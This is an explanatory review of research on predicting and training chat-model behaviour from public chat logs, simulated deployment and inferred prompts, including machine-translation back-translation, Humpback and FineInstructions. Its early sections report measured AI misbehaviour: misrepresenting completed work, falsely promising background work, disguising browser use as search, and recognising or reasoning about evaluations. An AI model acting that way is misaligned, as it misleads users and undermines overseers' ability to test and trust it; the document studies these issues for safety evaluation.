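An old and unrepresentative log could still be good enough for some purposes. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested this at OpenAI by using WildChat to estimate how often models misbehave in ChatGPT.

Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 random WildChat conversations, removed the last answer from each, and had five models write a new one. The models were o3 and the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A grader built on GPT-5 Thinking then checked the answers for 19 kinds of bad behaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as extremism or sexual content, and eight were forms of misalignment, such as lying about tools. To measure the true rates of these behaviours, Sheahan and Carroll used at least around 200,000 conversations per model from ChatGPT's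 production traffic.

For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predictions were off by a factor of roughly three or less on average. Across all five models, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the true rate. So if WildChat gave a rate of 10 in 100,000, the rate in ChatGPT could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 110 in 100,000. The correlation between predicted and true rates across the five models was 0.65, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 1.2, where 1 would mean that the two rose in proportion.

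The correlation of 0.65 is limited evidence because the rates spanned four orders of magnitude. WildChat could produce a decent correlation just by showing that some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, which an evaluator may already know. To check for this, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models within each category. The average rank correlation was 0.57 across 18 categories, so WildChat does seem to reveal differences between models, though a ranking of five models is a rough measure.

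The predictions were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic use, where a model works through a task with tools. These include misrepresenting completed work and promising to carry on in the background. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others, apparently also across all five models. If 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11, the typical agentic error must have been smaller than this, and a few very large errors probably raised the average. A separate statistical score that allows for rare events was also significantly worse in these categories. WildChat has few agentic conversations. In the sample, about two-thirds of conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

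The eleven content categories are the most relevant to refusal training because they measure something close to harmful compliance. None of the 19 categories covers over-refusal, so the test can't show whether WildChat predicts how often a model refuses harmless requests.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to look for serious misalignment. They collected answers to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four companies, and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to check them for any misalignment. Eleven of these models also had Petri scores, and the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. This suggests that artificial prompts can be used to rank models correctly even if they are unrealistic. However, Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both rankings may mostly reflect general quality. A developer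 also can't learn from a correct ranking how often a model will fail.

### Replaying ChatGPT's own conversations

The WildChat test grew out of a method called deployment simulation. Before releasing a model, OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next answer. OpenAI uses the rate of bad answers to forecast how often the new model will give them after release, and can then check the forecast.

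Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The sample came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. The forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For these models, the average error was 1.75 using recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44 using WildChat.

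Williams and colleagues also compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts. For kinds of disallowed content whose production rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the test, so it could not predict a change. With smaller changes included, the scores were closer, at 20 and 16 out of 27.

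The difficult prompts also came from real ChatGPT traffic, but OpenAI had selected them because they had made earlier models misbehave. Their real wording was not enough to make them good predictors, and anyone who keeps only the most challenging real requests may have the same problem.

The method's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the true rate was 35.2.

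To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the same simulated environment on two sets of conversations, one from GPT-5.2's deployment and one from GPT-5.4's own. Any difference between the two results had to come from changes in the conversations. They also compared the simulated result for GPT-5.4's own conversations with its real production rate, which isolated faults in the simulation, such as tools that behaved differently than they would in ChatGPT. These faults caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulated environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

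This is good evidence that small changes in what people ask, over a few months and within one product, do not ruin a forecast, but it is much weaker evidence about inferred prompts. Both sets of conversations came from people using ChatGPT for their own purposes, so they had the same kinds of omissions, typing errors and half-explained problems. Replacing them with inferred prompts would change all of these at once. WildChat differs more from current traffic, but people wrote its prompts too. A direct test would repeat the procedure with inferred prompts in place of the WildChat conversations and compare the errors. Neither study did this.

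### Whether models notice that a prompt is artificial

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. If it refuses a harmful request for this reason, the test will underestimate how often it complies with such requests in ordinary use.

To look for evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how others were overseeing it.

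| | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Hand-built tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript judged to be an evaluation | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The difference is very large, but the hand-built tests were easy to detect. They included competition mathematics and coding benchmarks, and the detector relied largely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. A prompt inferred from a web page about kettles would lack these clues. It might have others, such as an unusually complete description of the problem, but Williams and colleagues did not run the detector on inferred prompts.

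The transcript measure shows that GPT-5.2 can tell tests from real use when asked, but not that it acts on the difference. On the coding and mathematics benchmarks, GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning, even though the detector recognised nearly all of them as evaluations.

The detector also misclassified some real conversations as tests. These were mostly conversations in which people informally tested what ChatGPT could do or asked for help with schoolwork. Many people in LMSYS-Chat-1M are trying out models, so a detector like this might misclassify many of the dataset's real requests too.

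## Back-translation in machine translation

Machine translation researchers trained models on inferred inputs years before chat model developers did. They later checked whether these models also worked on sentences people had written from scratch. This check is the closest parallel to testing refusals on real requests.

### Machine-made input, human output

A translation model learns from pairs of sentences, one in the source language and one in the target language. Such pairs are scarce, but text in the target language alone is plentiful. For English to German, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, had 4.2 million pairs and another 160 million German sentences. They trained a German-to-English model on the pairs and used it to translate 3.6 million of the German sentences. Then they trained an English-to-German model on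 the real pairs plus the new ones, which matched machine-made English with human-written German. This method is called back-translation. The German sentence corresponds to the response, and the machine-made English to the inferred prompt.

The new pairs raised the BLEU score by 2.8 to 3.4 points. BLEU rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of words it shares with a human reference translation.

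Poor English can still be useful as training input. Suppose the German sentence is "Der Wasserkocher ist verkalkt" (the kettle is full of limescale), and the reverse model translates it as "The water cooker is calcified." The final model learns to produce a natural German sentence from clumsy English. At worst, it learns to translate "water cooker", which users are unlikely to type. If the developer had instead machine-translated English text into German and used the output as the target, the model would have learned to write clumsy German.

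Sennrich and colleagues tested how much the quality of the English matters by using reverse models of different strengths. The best and worst reverse models were 6 BLEU points apart, but the final models differed by only 0.6 to 0.7 points. But the English had to carry some meaning. When they replaced it with a placeholder, the gain shrank to between 0.4 and 1 point, and with too many such examples the model stopped using its input.

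### Why unlikely sentences worked better

Sennrich and colleagues generated most of their English with beam search, which looks for the most probable translation. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2018) compared beam search with four alternatives. Greedy search takes the most probable word at each step. Sampling draws each word at random according to its probability, and a restricted version draws only from the ten most likely words. The fourth method takes beam-search sentences, deletes about a tenth of the words, replaces about a tenth with a blank, and shuffles words by up to three positions.

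Edunov and colleagues used each method to produce 24 million English-German pairs, which they added to 5.2 million real ones. They separately measured the perplexity of the English sentences, or how badly a language model trained on human text predicts them. Human sentences had a perplexity of 75.

| Source of the added English | Average BLEU | Perplexity of the English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (real pairs only) | 31.00 | |
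| Beam search | 31.78 | 72 |
| Greedy search | 31.96 | not measured |
| Sampling from the top ten words | 32.94 | 87 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 33.51 | 500 |
| Beam search plus noise | 33.43 | 2,824 |

Edunov and colleagues attribute these results to variety. Beam search picks the most predictable wording, so its sentences cover too little of what people write. The final model fitted the beam-search pairs very easily, so it had little to learn from them. Varied or damaged sentences were harder to fit and prepared the model for the reorderings and substitutions in real text. This is consistent with the theoretical argument against always choosing the most likely prompt.

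However, the perplexities are evidence against the idea that inputs help because they are realistic. Beam search came closest to human English on this measure but gave the smallest improvement, although an average can hide a lack of variety, as it can with prompt length. The damaged sentences were unlike anything a person would write, yet they worked almost as well as sampling.

Edunov and colleagues also measured how much guessing the input reduces the benefit of extra data. They started with 640,000 real pairs and added the German sentences from the rest of their real data, paired with either their original English or sampled English. The German was the same in both cases, so any difference had to come from the guesses. On news, the guessed English gave 83% of the improvement that the real English gave. On a mixture of parliamentary, web and news text, it gave 67%.

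Sampling did worse than beam search when there were only 80,000 real sentence pairs, probably because the reverse model was already so poor that extra randomness made its output useless.

### What the noise was doing

Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, suspected that the noise helped simply by marking which sentences were synthetic. To test this, they left out the noise and put a special tag at the start of each back-translated sentence. For English to German, ordinary back-translation averaged 33.12 BLEU, noise raised this to 34.70, and the tag raised it to 34.83. Using both gave 34.52, no better than either alone.

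Two more experiments support their explanation. When they trained only on back-translations, with no real pairs to tell them apart from, noise lowered the score by about a point. When they added the same noise to the real pairs, the score fell to 32.07, and tagging the back-translations brought it back up to 33.53. If noise helped by adding variety, it should have helped in both cases.

Caswell and colleagues think that back-translations teach a model fluent German but also bad habits, such as translating word for word. Tagging the back-translations lets the model limit these habits to tagged input. When they put the tag on real test sentences, BLEU fell by 2.9 points on average and the model copied more words from the English. For English to French, untagged beam-search data lowered average BLEU from 32.8 to 29.2, while tagged data raised it to 34.1.

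This is strong evidence about deliberate noise but weaker evidence about sampling, which they did not test. Sampled sentences are also easy to distinguish from human ones, so part of their advantage could come from the same effect. Li and colleagues later used a similar tag for Humpback.

### Original and translated input

Translated text, which researchers call translationese, tends to be simpler and more standardised than text written from scratch, and it keeps traces of the language it came from. People find it hard to spot, but classifiers can identify it reliably, as Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019) note in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*.

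According to *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019), half the inputs in the standard tests from WMT, an annual translation competition, were themselves translations between 2014 and 2018. Back-translated training data for an English-to-German model resemble that half of the test, because both pair an original German sentence with English derived from it. A model could therefore score well by being good at translating translated English, although most users want to translate text that people wrote in English.

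Translated input can also make a system look better than it is. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) reports that human translations from Chinese were significantly better than a machine's when the source text was originally written in Chinese, but not when it had been translated from English.

*On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2019) tests models with and without back-translation on both kinds of input. It reports BLEU and ratings from professional translators, who compared each translation with its source and rated how correct and complete it was. The table gives the change from adding back-translation, with the human ratings in standard deviations.

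| Direction | BLEU, original input | Human rating, original input | BLEU, translated input | Human rating, translated input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English to German | −1.4 | +0.13 | +7.6 | +0.11 |
| German to English | −1.7 | +0.10 | +5.7 | +0.07 |
| English to Russian | +0.6 | +0.31 | +10.1 | +0.10 |
| Russian to English | −2.6 | +0.25 | +8.5 | +0.09 |

In all four directions, the translators saw a larger improvement from back-translation on original input than on translated input, even though back-translation brought no improvement in BLEU on original text.

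Edunov and colleagues attribute the pattern to the reference translations. When the input is original, the reference is a translation, so it is written in translationese. A model trained with back-translation writes more natural German, but this doesn't raise its BLEU score because the reference is less natural. They also had translators put the original sentences into the other language and back, which gave them the same content in original and translated wording. The translated wording was easier for every model. It raised BLEU by an average of 8.1 points with back-translation and 7.6 without, so back-translation making models better at handling translated input explains very little of the pattern.

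Bogoychev and Sennrich had four native English speakers rate translations from French on a scale of 1 to 5. For text originally written in French, back-translation raised fluency from 3.87 to 4.05. Adequacy, meaning how much of the content survived, did not differ significantly (4.15 with back-translation and 4.18 without). Bogoychev and Sennrich also point out that the originally French and originally English halves of a test differ in topic, because French newspapers cover stories such as local elections in Quebec, while English ones cover mostly American or international news.

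In *Tagged Back-translation Revisited*, Marie, Rubino and Fujita (2020) found much larger losses. With plenty of real pairs available, adding 25 million untagged back-translations lowered BLEU on original text in every test, by up to 12.1 points, and raised it on translated text by up to 10.4. Tagging the back-translations turned the 12.1-point loss into a gain of 1.5. Marie and colleagues had no human raters, so unnatural references could account for some of the loss. But it is hard to attribute 12 points to that alone, since Edunov and colleagues never saw a drop of more than 2.6. Marie and colleagues also used beam search, which may have made their back-translations more harmful.

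The low-resource results are more encouraging. With only 200,000 real pairs, untagged back-translations improved BLEU on original text in every test, by 0.7 to 12.4 points. Few developers have many real harmful requests, so the low-resource setting may be the fairer comparison for refusal training.

### Back-translation with large language models

Back-translation is still in use. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes translation for 1,600 languages, uses it to prepare training data and estimates the quality of each synthetic pair.

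Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026), in *Back-Translation Still Matters*, tested whether the target still needs to be human text. They gave a small Llama model 1,000 real pairs and 40,000 sentences in each language, for English with Odia and English with Swahili. After three rounds of training on its own translations, the model produced no Odia script in 99% of its translations into Odia. Back-translation with beam search beat a model trained on ten times as many real pairs on all 16 measures. It also beat continued pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the human sentences, on 15 of them.

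Beam search also beat sampling on all 16 measures, as Edunov and colleagues had found for small datasets. None of Bathla and colleagues' six research questions is about the difference between original and translated input, so their results do not settle whether large language models have the problem that Marie and colleagues found.

### How far the parallel with refusals goes

A German sentence largely determines what its English source meant, so the reverse model usually gets the meaning right, though it may choose odd words. The kettle paragraph, by contrast, fits several different requests, so a backward model can write a natural prompt and still infer the wrong request. The 67% to 83% that Edunov and colleagues measured is therefore probably too high an estimate for inferred prompts.

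Much of the benefit of back-translation also comes from the human text on the output side, which refusal training discards. On original text, the most consistent improvement was in fluency, which the model learned from those human sentences. Bathla and colleagues' experiment means that the success of back-translation is weak evidence for refusal training on inferred prompts. It does not imply that training on generated refusals would make a model collapse, because language models can already write a decent refusal, whereas the model in the experiment could barely write Odia.

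A translation model also translates whatever input it gets, whereas a chat model may comply or refuse. Unfamiliar wording might make a translation a little worse, but it could turn a chat model's refusal into full compliance. Errors in the inferred input matter more for chat models for the same reason. In Edunov and colleagues' 2018 experiments, one of the sampled sentences began with "Mr President", which was not in the German. That error does little damage in translation, but a similar one in refusal data could remove the detail that made a request harmful, and the model would then learn to refuse a harmless request.

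Tags could be risky too. They work in translation because the model also learns the same task from untagged real pairs, so it can still translate without a tag. If nearly all the refusals in a training set followed tagged prompts, the model might learn to refuse only when a tag is present, and so fail to refuse real requests, which have no tag.

The testing method carries over more easily than the training method. In 2019 WMT restricted its news tests to sentences originally written in the source language. A developer could likewise report separate refusal rates for harmful requests that people typed and those that a model inferred. Scoring would be simpler than in translation because a refusal doesn't have to match the wording of a reference, but someone would still have to decide which requests warrant refusal.

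## Instructions predicted for web documents

In 2023 Li and colleagues applied back-translation to chat models by training Humpback on web text paired with prompts that a backward model had inferred. Later researchers rewrote the text, took the wording of the prompts from real users, or checked more strictly that each prompt fit its text. These changes mostly produced better models, but only some made the prompts more like real requests.

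### Humpback's recipe

Li and colleagues took their 3,200 seed pairs from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote for training chat models. They used only opening prompts in English and the answers that human annotators had ranked highest. The volunteers wrote mostly to build a dataset rather than because they needed an answer, so their prompts are not quite real requests.

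The web text came from ClueWeb, a collection of popular web pages. Li and colleagues cut the pages into segments, each containing the text under one heading. They kept segments of 600 to 3,000 characters and dropped those whose headings contained words such as "advertisement" or "forum". They then sampled 502,000 of the remaining segments.

The backward model then generated a prompt for each segment. For a page describing diamond cuts, it generated "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era." For a page advertising a company's inclusive sports coaching, it generated a prompt from the point of view of the company's owner, asking what to put in the materials for parents. Readers of such a page are more likely to be parents looking for a coach.

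After the forward model had scored every pair out of five, Li and colleagues trained an improved model on the highest-scoring pairs, used it to rescore all the pairs, and chose the final training data based on the new scores.

The scoring instructions cover only the answer, not whether anyone would send the prompt. A text gets 1 if it is vague, off-topic or reads like a forum post, 3 if it is helpful but reads like a blog or a web page, and 5 if it is a perfect answer from an AI assistant.

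Filtering by score can remove natural prompts. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, which reuses the scoring instructions, gives the example of a news article about an unpopular light-rail system. The inferred prompt was "Why doesn't anybody ride the train in San Jose?" A frustrated resident might well exaggerate like that, but the pair scored only 3, so the filter would have discarded it.

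The scores were also unreliable. One of Humpback's researchers labelled 250 pairs by hand and considered 20% of them high quality. Of the pairs that the original scoring model selected, 44% were high quality, and the model missed 91% of the high-quality pairs. The improved model raised the first figure to 52% and lowered the second to 56%. GPT-4 was far more accurate, as 88% of its selections were high quality and it missed only 8% of the high-quality pairs.

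### What the scores did to the prompts

Curation had a large effect on the length of the prompts.

| Prompts | Number | Average length in characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seed data | 3,200 | 148 |
| All inferred prompts | 502,133 | 352 |
| Inferred, score of at least 4 | 195,043 | 206 |
| Inferred, score of at least 4.5 | 41,821 | 115 |

The inferred prompts started out more than twice as long as the seed prompts, and the best-scored ones ended up shorter. The scores rate the answers, so the shortening is probably a side effect. A web page can fully answer a short, general question but is likely to miss at least one demand in a long one.

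By the crude measure of average length, curation moved Humpback's inferred prompts closer to the volunteers' prompts in the seed data and further from real users' messages. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* gives an average prompt length of 40 tokens in Open Assistant, the source of the seed data, and 31 in Humpback's final data. Assuming the same number of characters per token, the full set of inferred prompts would average about 95 tokens. The average user message has 70 tokens in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 296 in WildChat.

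The spread of prompt lengths would be more informative than the averages, but the published figures can't all be right. The reported standard deviation is 298 characters for prompts that scored at least 4 and 134 for the full set. Those prompts make up 39% of the full set, so given the reported averages, the full set's standard deviation must be at least 219.

### Inferred pairs needed the seed data

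Li and colleagues tested the data by training LLaMA models on it and having GPT-4 compare the models' answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it won.

Training on uncurated pairs did not help, regardless of how many there were. Training on curated pairs alone helped, and more pairs helped more, but the results were no better than with the seed data. Combining the curated pairs with the seed data produced the large improvement. The 65-billion-parameter Humpback, trained on about 45,000 pairs in total, had a win rate of 83.7%, compared with 62.7% for LIMA, a model of the same size trained on 1,000 hand-picked examples.

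Li and colleagues think the two sources complement each other because the seed data have the style of an AI assistant and the web data add variety. The results fit this view, but the experiment can't show how much the inferred prompts limited the model's performance. The two sources differ in their answers as well as their prompts, since only the seed answers were written for a chat assistant.

Some of Humpback's failures, such as its inability to draw a cat in text characters, point to a mismatch with real requests. One test prompt asked for a string of letters that a Braille printer would turn into a picture for the writer's blind girlfriend. Hardly any web page contains such a string, so a backward model working from web pages would almost never infer that request. This is an example of the text gap, which a better backward model wouldn't close.

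### Tags and a small safety check

Li and colleagues adapted tags from machine translation, using "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant" for the seed data and "Answer with knowledge from web search" for the web data.

A model trained with these tags and given both at test time had a win rate of 66.5%, compared with 60.0% for a model trained and tested without them. The win rate was 62.7% when a model trained with the tags was given only the seed tag, or no tag, at test time. Each figure has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the tags probably helped, but the evidence is not strong.

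The choice of tag may have affected safety too. Humpback wasn't deliberately trained to refuse requests, but when Li and colleagues gave it 30 potentially sensitive prompts, it tended to answer cautiously or decline. For instance, it wouldn't recommend anything to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog. Its answers tended to be safer with the seed tag.

They report no counts for this comparison and used only 30 prompts, so the result is only suggestive. If it holds up, it is probably because the cautious behaviour came from the human-written seed data and remained partly associated with that data's tag. Tagged refusal data could have the same problem.

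### Separating the prompts from the answers

Web text is often a poor answer even when the prompt suits it. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* deals with this by having Llama-2-70B-chat rewrite each text as an answer to its inferred prompt. The texts came from Dolma, a free collection of web documents. With 12,800 pairs and a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering the pairs gave a win rate of 71.7%, rewriting the answers 73.4%, and doing both 74.4%.

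The researchers also trained the same model on ShareGPT, a set of real ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. The model's win rate was then 72.7%, slightly lower than when it was trained on inferred prompts and rewritten answers. Because the prompts and answers both differed, this comparison also can't isolate the effect of the prompts.

To compare the prompts alone, the researchers then took 12,800 from each dataset, discarded the original answers, and had Llama-2-70B-chat answer every prompt. They trained a model on each set of pairs. The model trained on the filtered inferred prompts did better than those trained on prompts from Alpaca and Self-Instruct, which language models had generated from a few example tasks without any documents. It did worse than the model trained on real requests from ShareGPT.

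Length explains part of ShareGPT's advantage. ShareGPT prompts averaged 264 tokens and the inferred ones 69. When the researchers removed the longest ShareGPT prompts to make the averages about equal, the advantage shrank but did not disappear. The inferred prompts also contained fewer distinct three-word sequences. An automatic tagger found slightly fewer topics and intentions in them, 5.6 per prompt compared with 6.2 for ShareGPT.

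This is good evidence that real requests have some value for training that inferred prompts lack, at least for making a model helpful. The experiment did not cover refusals, and it used only one family of models. ShareGPT's users also chose which conversations to publish and may have left out the dull and failed ones, so some of the advantage could come from that selection rather than from the prompts being real.

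The researchers suspect that their inferred prompts are short because the backward model learned from Open Assistant's short prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because Humpback's seed data came from the same source and its final prompts were less than half as long. The two projects used different documents, base models, filters and temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. Humpback used 0.7 and the later researchers used 1.0, which should give more varied prompts.

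*HSS-Synth* (2026) describes a method that filters inferred prompts instead of rewriting answers to fit them. A model answers each inferred question, and the method keeps the pair only if this new answer is consistent with the original document. The query "kettle limescail vinegar how much" would probably fail, because it could lead to many different answers. The check is sensible if the aim is to teach accurate answers, but it favours prompts that state everything explicitly.

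### Templates from real queries

Patel and colleagues addressed the wording by starting from queries people had written. Their dataset, FineInstructions, draws on about 21.5 million queries from 20 sources. Only about 1.2 million came from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Most of the others were questions to forums or search engines, so the wording is real, but much of it was never meant for a chatbot.

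A small language model turned these queries into the 18 million templates. One reads "what effects does ... have?", with a blank for a medical or psychological condition. For each template, the model also described the kind of document that would suit it.

Patel and colleagues matched templates with documents by training an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors, to place each document close to the templates it could fill. They represented each document by six vectors, one for the whole text and five for different parts of it, so that the questions would not all be about the same passage.

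The system then selected six templates for each document from the close matches. Some templates have one blank and others have more than ten. Patel and colleagues weighted the selection so that the mix of simple and complex templates would match that in WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and two other collections of chat prompts. They did not weight it to match the topics or kinds of request in those collections.

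Another small model filled in the blanks and extracted an answer, at least 80% of which had to be copied from the document. A judge model then scored each pair out of 5, and pairs scoring at least 4 went into the dataset. The system generated 1.08 billion prompts from a collection of about 300 billion tokens.

A pair can be unrealistic even when its wording is real. One of the documents is a message to a mailing list for people with diabetes. The writer is annoyed with two other members and explains why she won't be flossing after every meal. The resulting prompt is "what effects does diabetes have?", and the answer covers gum disease, dry mouth and tooth loss. People do ask that question, but most would expect the answer to cover eyes, kidneys and nerves as well.

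### Did the realistic wording help?

Patel and colleagues used FineInstructions for pretraining in place of ordinary web text. They trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch, using the same source documents and the same number of training tokens for each method. The table shows results for the larger of two document collections. MixEval consists of questions from academic tests, and MT-Bench-101 scores are ratings out of 10. The last column shows how often the FineInstructions model won direct comparisons on AlpacaEval, a set of chat prompts.

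| Training data | MixEval | MixEval, hard version | MT-Bench-101 | FineInstructions wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original documents | 24.0% | 17.1% | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| Rephrased documents | 22.8% | 18.4% | 3.6 | 65.1% |
| Model-written questions and answers | 27.1% | 18.9% | 3.4 | 76.1% |
| Mixture of synthetic tasks | 24.5% | 16.7% | 3.6 | 65.9% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0% | 21.8% | 3.9 | |

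The advantage was even larger on the smaller collection, where the model trained on FineInstructions scored 31.7% on MixEval and the one trained on the original documents scored 17.8%. It also held on MixEval for 7-billion-parameter models, which scored 42.6% with FineInstructions and 33.0% with the original documents. But on MT-Bench-101, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on FineInstructions did no better than the one trained on the original documents (4.3 and 4.4).

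These comparisons of training data are well controlled, but they don't isolate the effect of realistic wording. The FineInstructions models had trained only on questions and answers, while the models trained on original documents had no special training in answering questions before the test. Many of the competing synthetic questions, such as "What club does Helen like?", made sense only next to their document.

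Patel and colleagues credit their pipeline's design, including its diverse, user-derived templates. They may be right, but testing this would require replacing the templates with model-written prompts while keeping the documents, answer format and filtering the same.

Filtering mattered less than it had for Humpback. The model trained on filtered data won 61.4% of comparisons with one trained on unfiltered data on the larger collection, but only 46.5% on the smaller collection. MixEval scores hardly changed on the larger collection. The matching step had presumably removed many of the bad pairs before they reached the judge.

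### The right wording in the wrong proportions

The templates make the generated prompts closer in form to real requests, but a template gets used only if some document can fill it. The mix of generated prompts is therefore very different from the mix of queries that Patel and colleagues collected.

| Source of the template | Queries collected | Share of generated prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stack Exchange forums | 10.6 million | 1% or less |
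| Reddit questions | 7.5 million | about 27% |
| GooAQ (search-engine questions) | 3.0 million | about 50% |
| WildChat | 0.66 million | about 6% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 0.56 million | about 9% |

A short search question with one blank fits thousands of web pages, but a forum question about a particular fault in a particular program fits very few. Only 4.3 million of the 18 million templates appear in the generated data. According to the curve Patel and colleagues fitted, doubling the number of documents increases the number of templates in use by only about 18%.

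The topics also differ from those of chat traffic. A language model classified 36.6% of the generated prompts as science, 10.4% as medicine and 0.25% as code. In Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations and 5.1% of Copilot's. Rough classifications and differing categories are unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference. Only 6.4% of the generated prompts were tasks, such as writing a critique, and the rest were requests for information. Creative writing alone made up 21.6% of those WildChat conversations.

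Templates narrow the guessing gap but barely affect the text gap. A developer who knew the right proportions could fix part of the text gap fairly easily by selecting a smaller dataset that matched them. Only 0.25% of the 1.08 billion prompts are about code, for example, but that is still 2.7 million prompts. Selection can't supply requests that no document answers, like the one for the Braille picture. It also can't restore the harmful queries that Patel and colleagues removed at the start. So if a developer filled these templates from harmful pages, the prompts would ask for harmful things in the words of people who wanted something harmless.

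### As varied as WildChat, but different

Researchers often report how diverse their generated prompts are, but a high diversity score does not necessarily mean the prompts are realistic. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) present WebR in *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*. The better of its datasets has a diversity score of 0.93, the same as WildChat's.

To calculate the score, Jiang and colleagues turned 10,000 prompts from each dataset into vectors. They measured the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, and subtracted the average from 1. If every vector has length 1, the average similarity is almost exactly the squared length of the average vector. The score therefore depends on the average vector's length, not its direction, so two datasets about entirely different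 subjects could get the same score.

Two datasets can have the same diversity but cover the same subjects in opposite proportions. Suppose one consists of 90% kettle questions and 10% tax questions, and the other has these shares reversed. If questions on the same subject have a similarity of 1 and questions on different subjects have a similarity of 0, the average similarity within each dataset is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Both datasets therefore have a diversity of 0.18, but the total variation distance between them is 0.8.

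In a third of WebR's 100,000 examples, the prompt is a request that a model inferred from a web page. In the rest, the prompt contains the page itself and a request to rework it. Jiang and colleagues chose this ratio because it gave the best results on benchmarks. They also told the model to make the requests for reworking detailed and specific, and to avoid the word "rewrite", which many people would probably use.

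Lexical diversity is no better as a test of realism. It is higher when a text goes on for longer without repeating many words. Zhu and colleagues measured it for SynthQuestions, their dataset of a million prompts inferred from web documents. SynthQuestions scored 77.2, between two collections of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M (59.9) and WildChat (86.6). If these scores measured realism, SynthQuestions would be more realistic than LMSYS-Chat-1M.

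The generated prompts were more demanding than the collected ones. About 4% of the prompts that Zhu and colleagues had collected, most of them from people, met all seven of their criteria. Before any filtering, 44.9% of the prompts they generated did so. This is unsurprising because the model had worked from examples that met all seven. Their cut-off of three criteria would have removed only 0.8% of the generated prompts, so most of the mismatch in difficulty was there before filtering.

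For refusal training, the more important difference is in harmful requests. Zhu and colleagues ran a safety classifier on SynthQuestions and found potential risks in 4.3% of the data, while OpenAI's classifier flagged 6.1% of WildChat's user messages as toxic. Most of the flagged material in SynthQuestions, 3.6% of the dataset, was specialised advice, which Zhu and colleagues do not consider directly harmful. Sexual content made up 0.06% of the dataset, compared with about 5.4% of WildChat's user messages. The classifiers and their categories differ, but probably not by enough to explain this gap. Self-harm and weapons capable of mass casualties each made up less than 0.03% of SynthQuestions.

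## Questions generated from documents compared with questions people ask

Developers often need to test a document search tool before it has users, so they have a language model write questions about the documents. Researchers can later compare these inferred prompts directly with the questions people ask about the same documents.

Retrieval means finding the passages in a collection that help answer a question, and many chatbots do this before they write a reply. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question, usually with a formula called BM25. Dense retrieval uses a model to turn questions and passages into vectors, and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone asking who the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*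 is. A passage that calls Sauron a "villain" would be hard to find with keyword search, but dense retrieval can match it to the question. Hybrid retrieval combines keyword search and dense retrieval.

### A university chatbot in Warsaw

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) studied a chatbot that answers students' questions about timetables, scholarships and similar matters at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. For comparison, 89 students supplied 322 questions in a survey about what they had recently needed to know.

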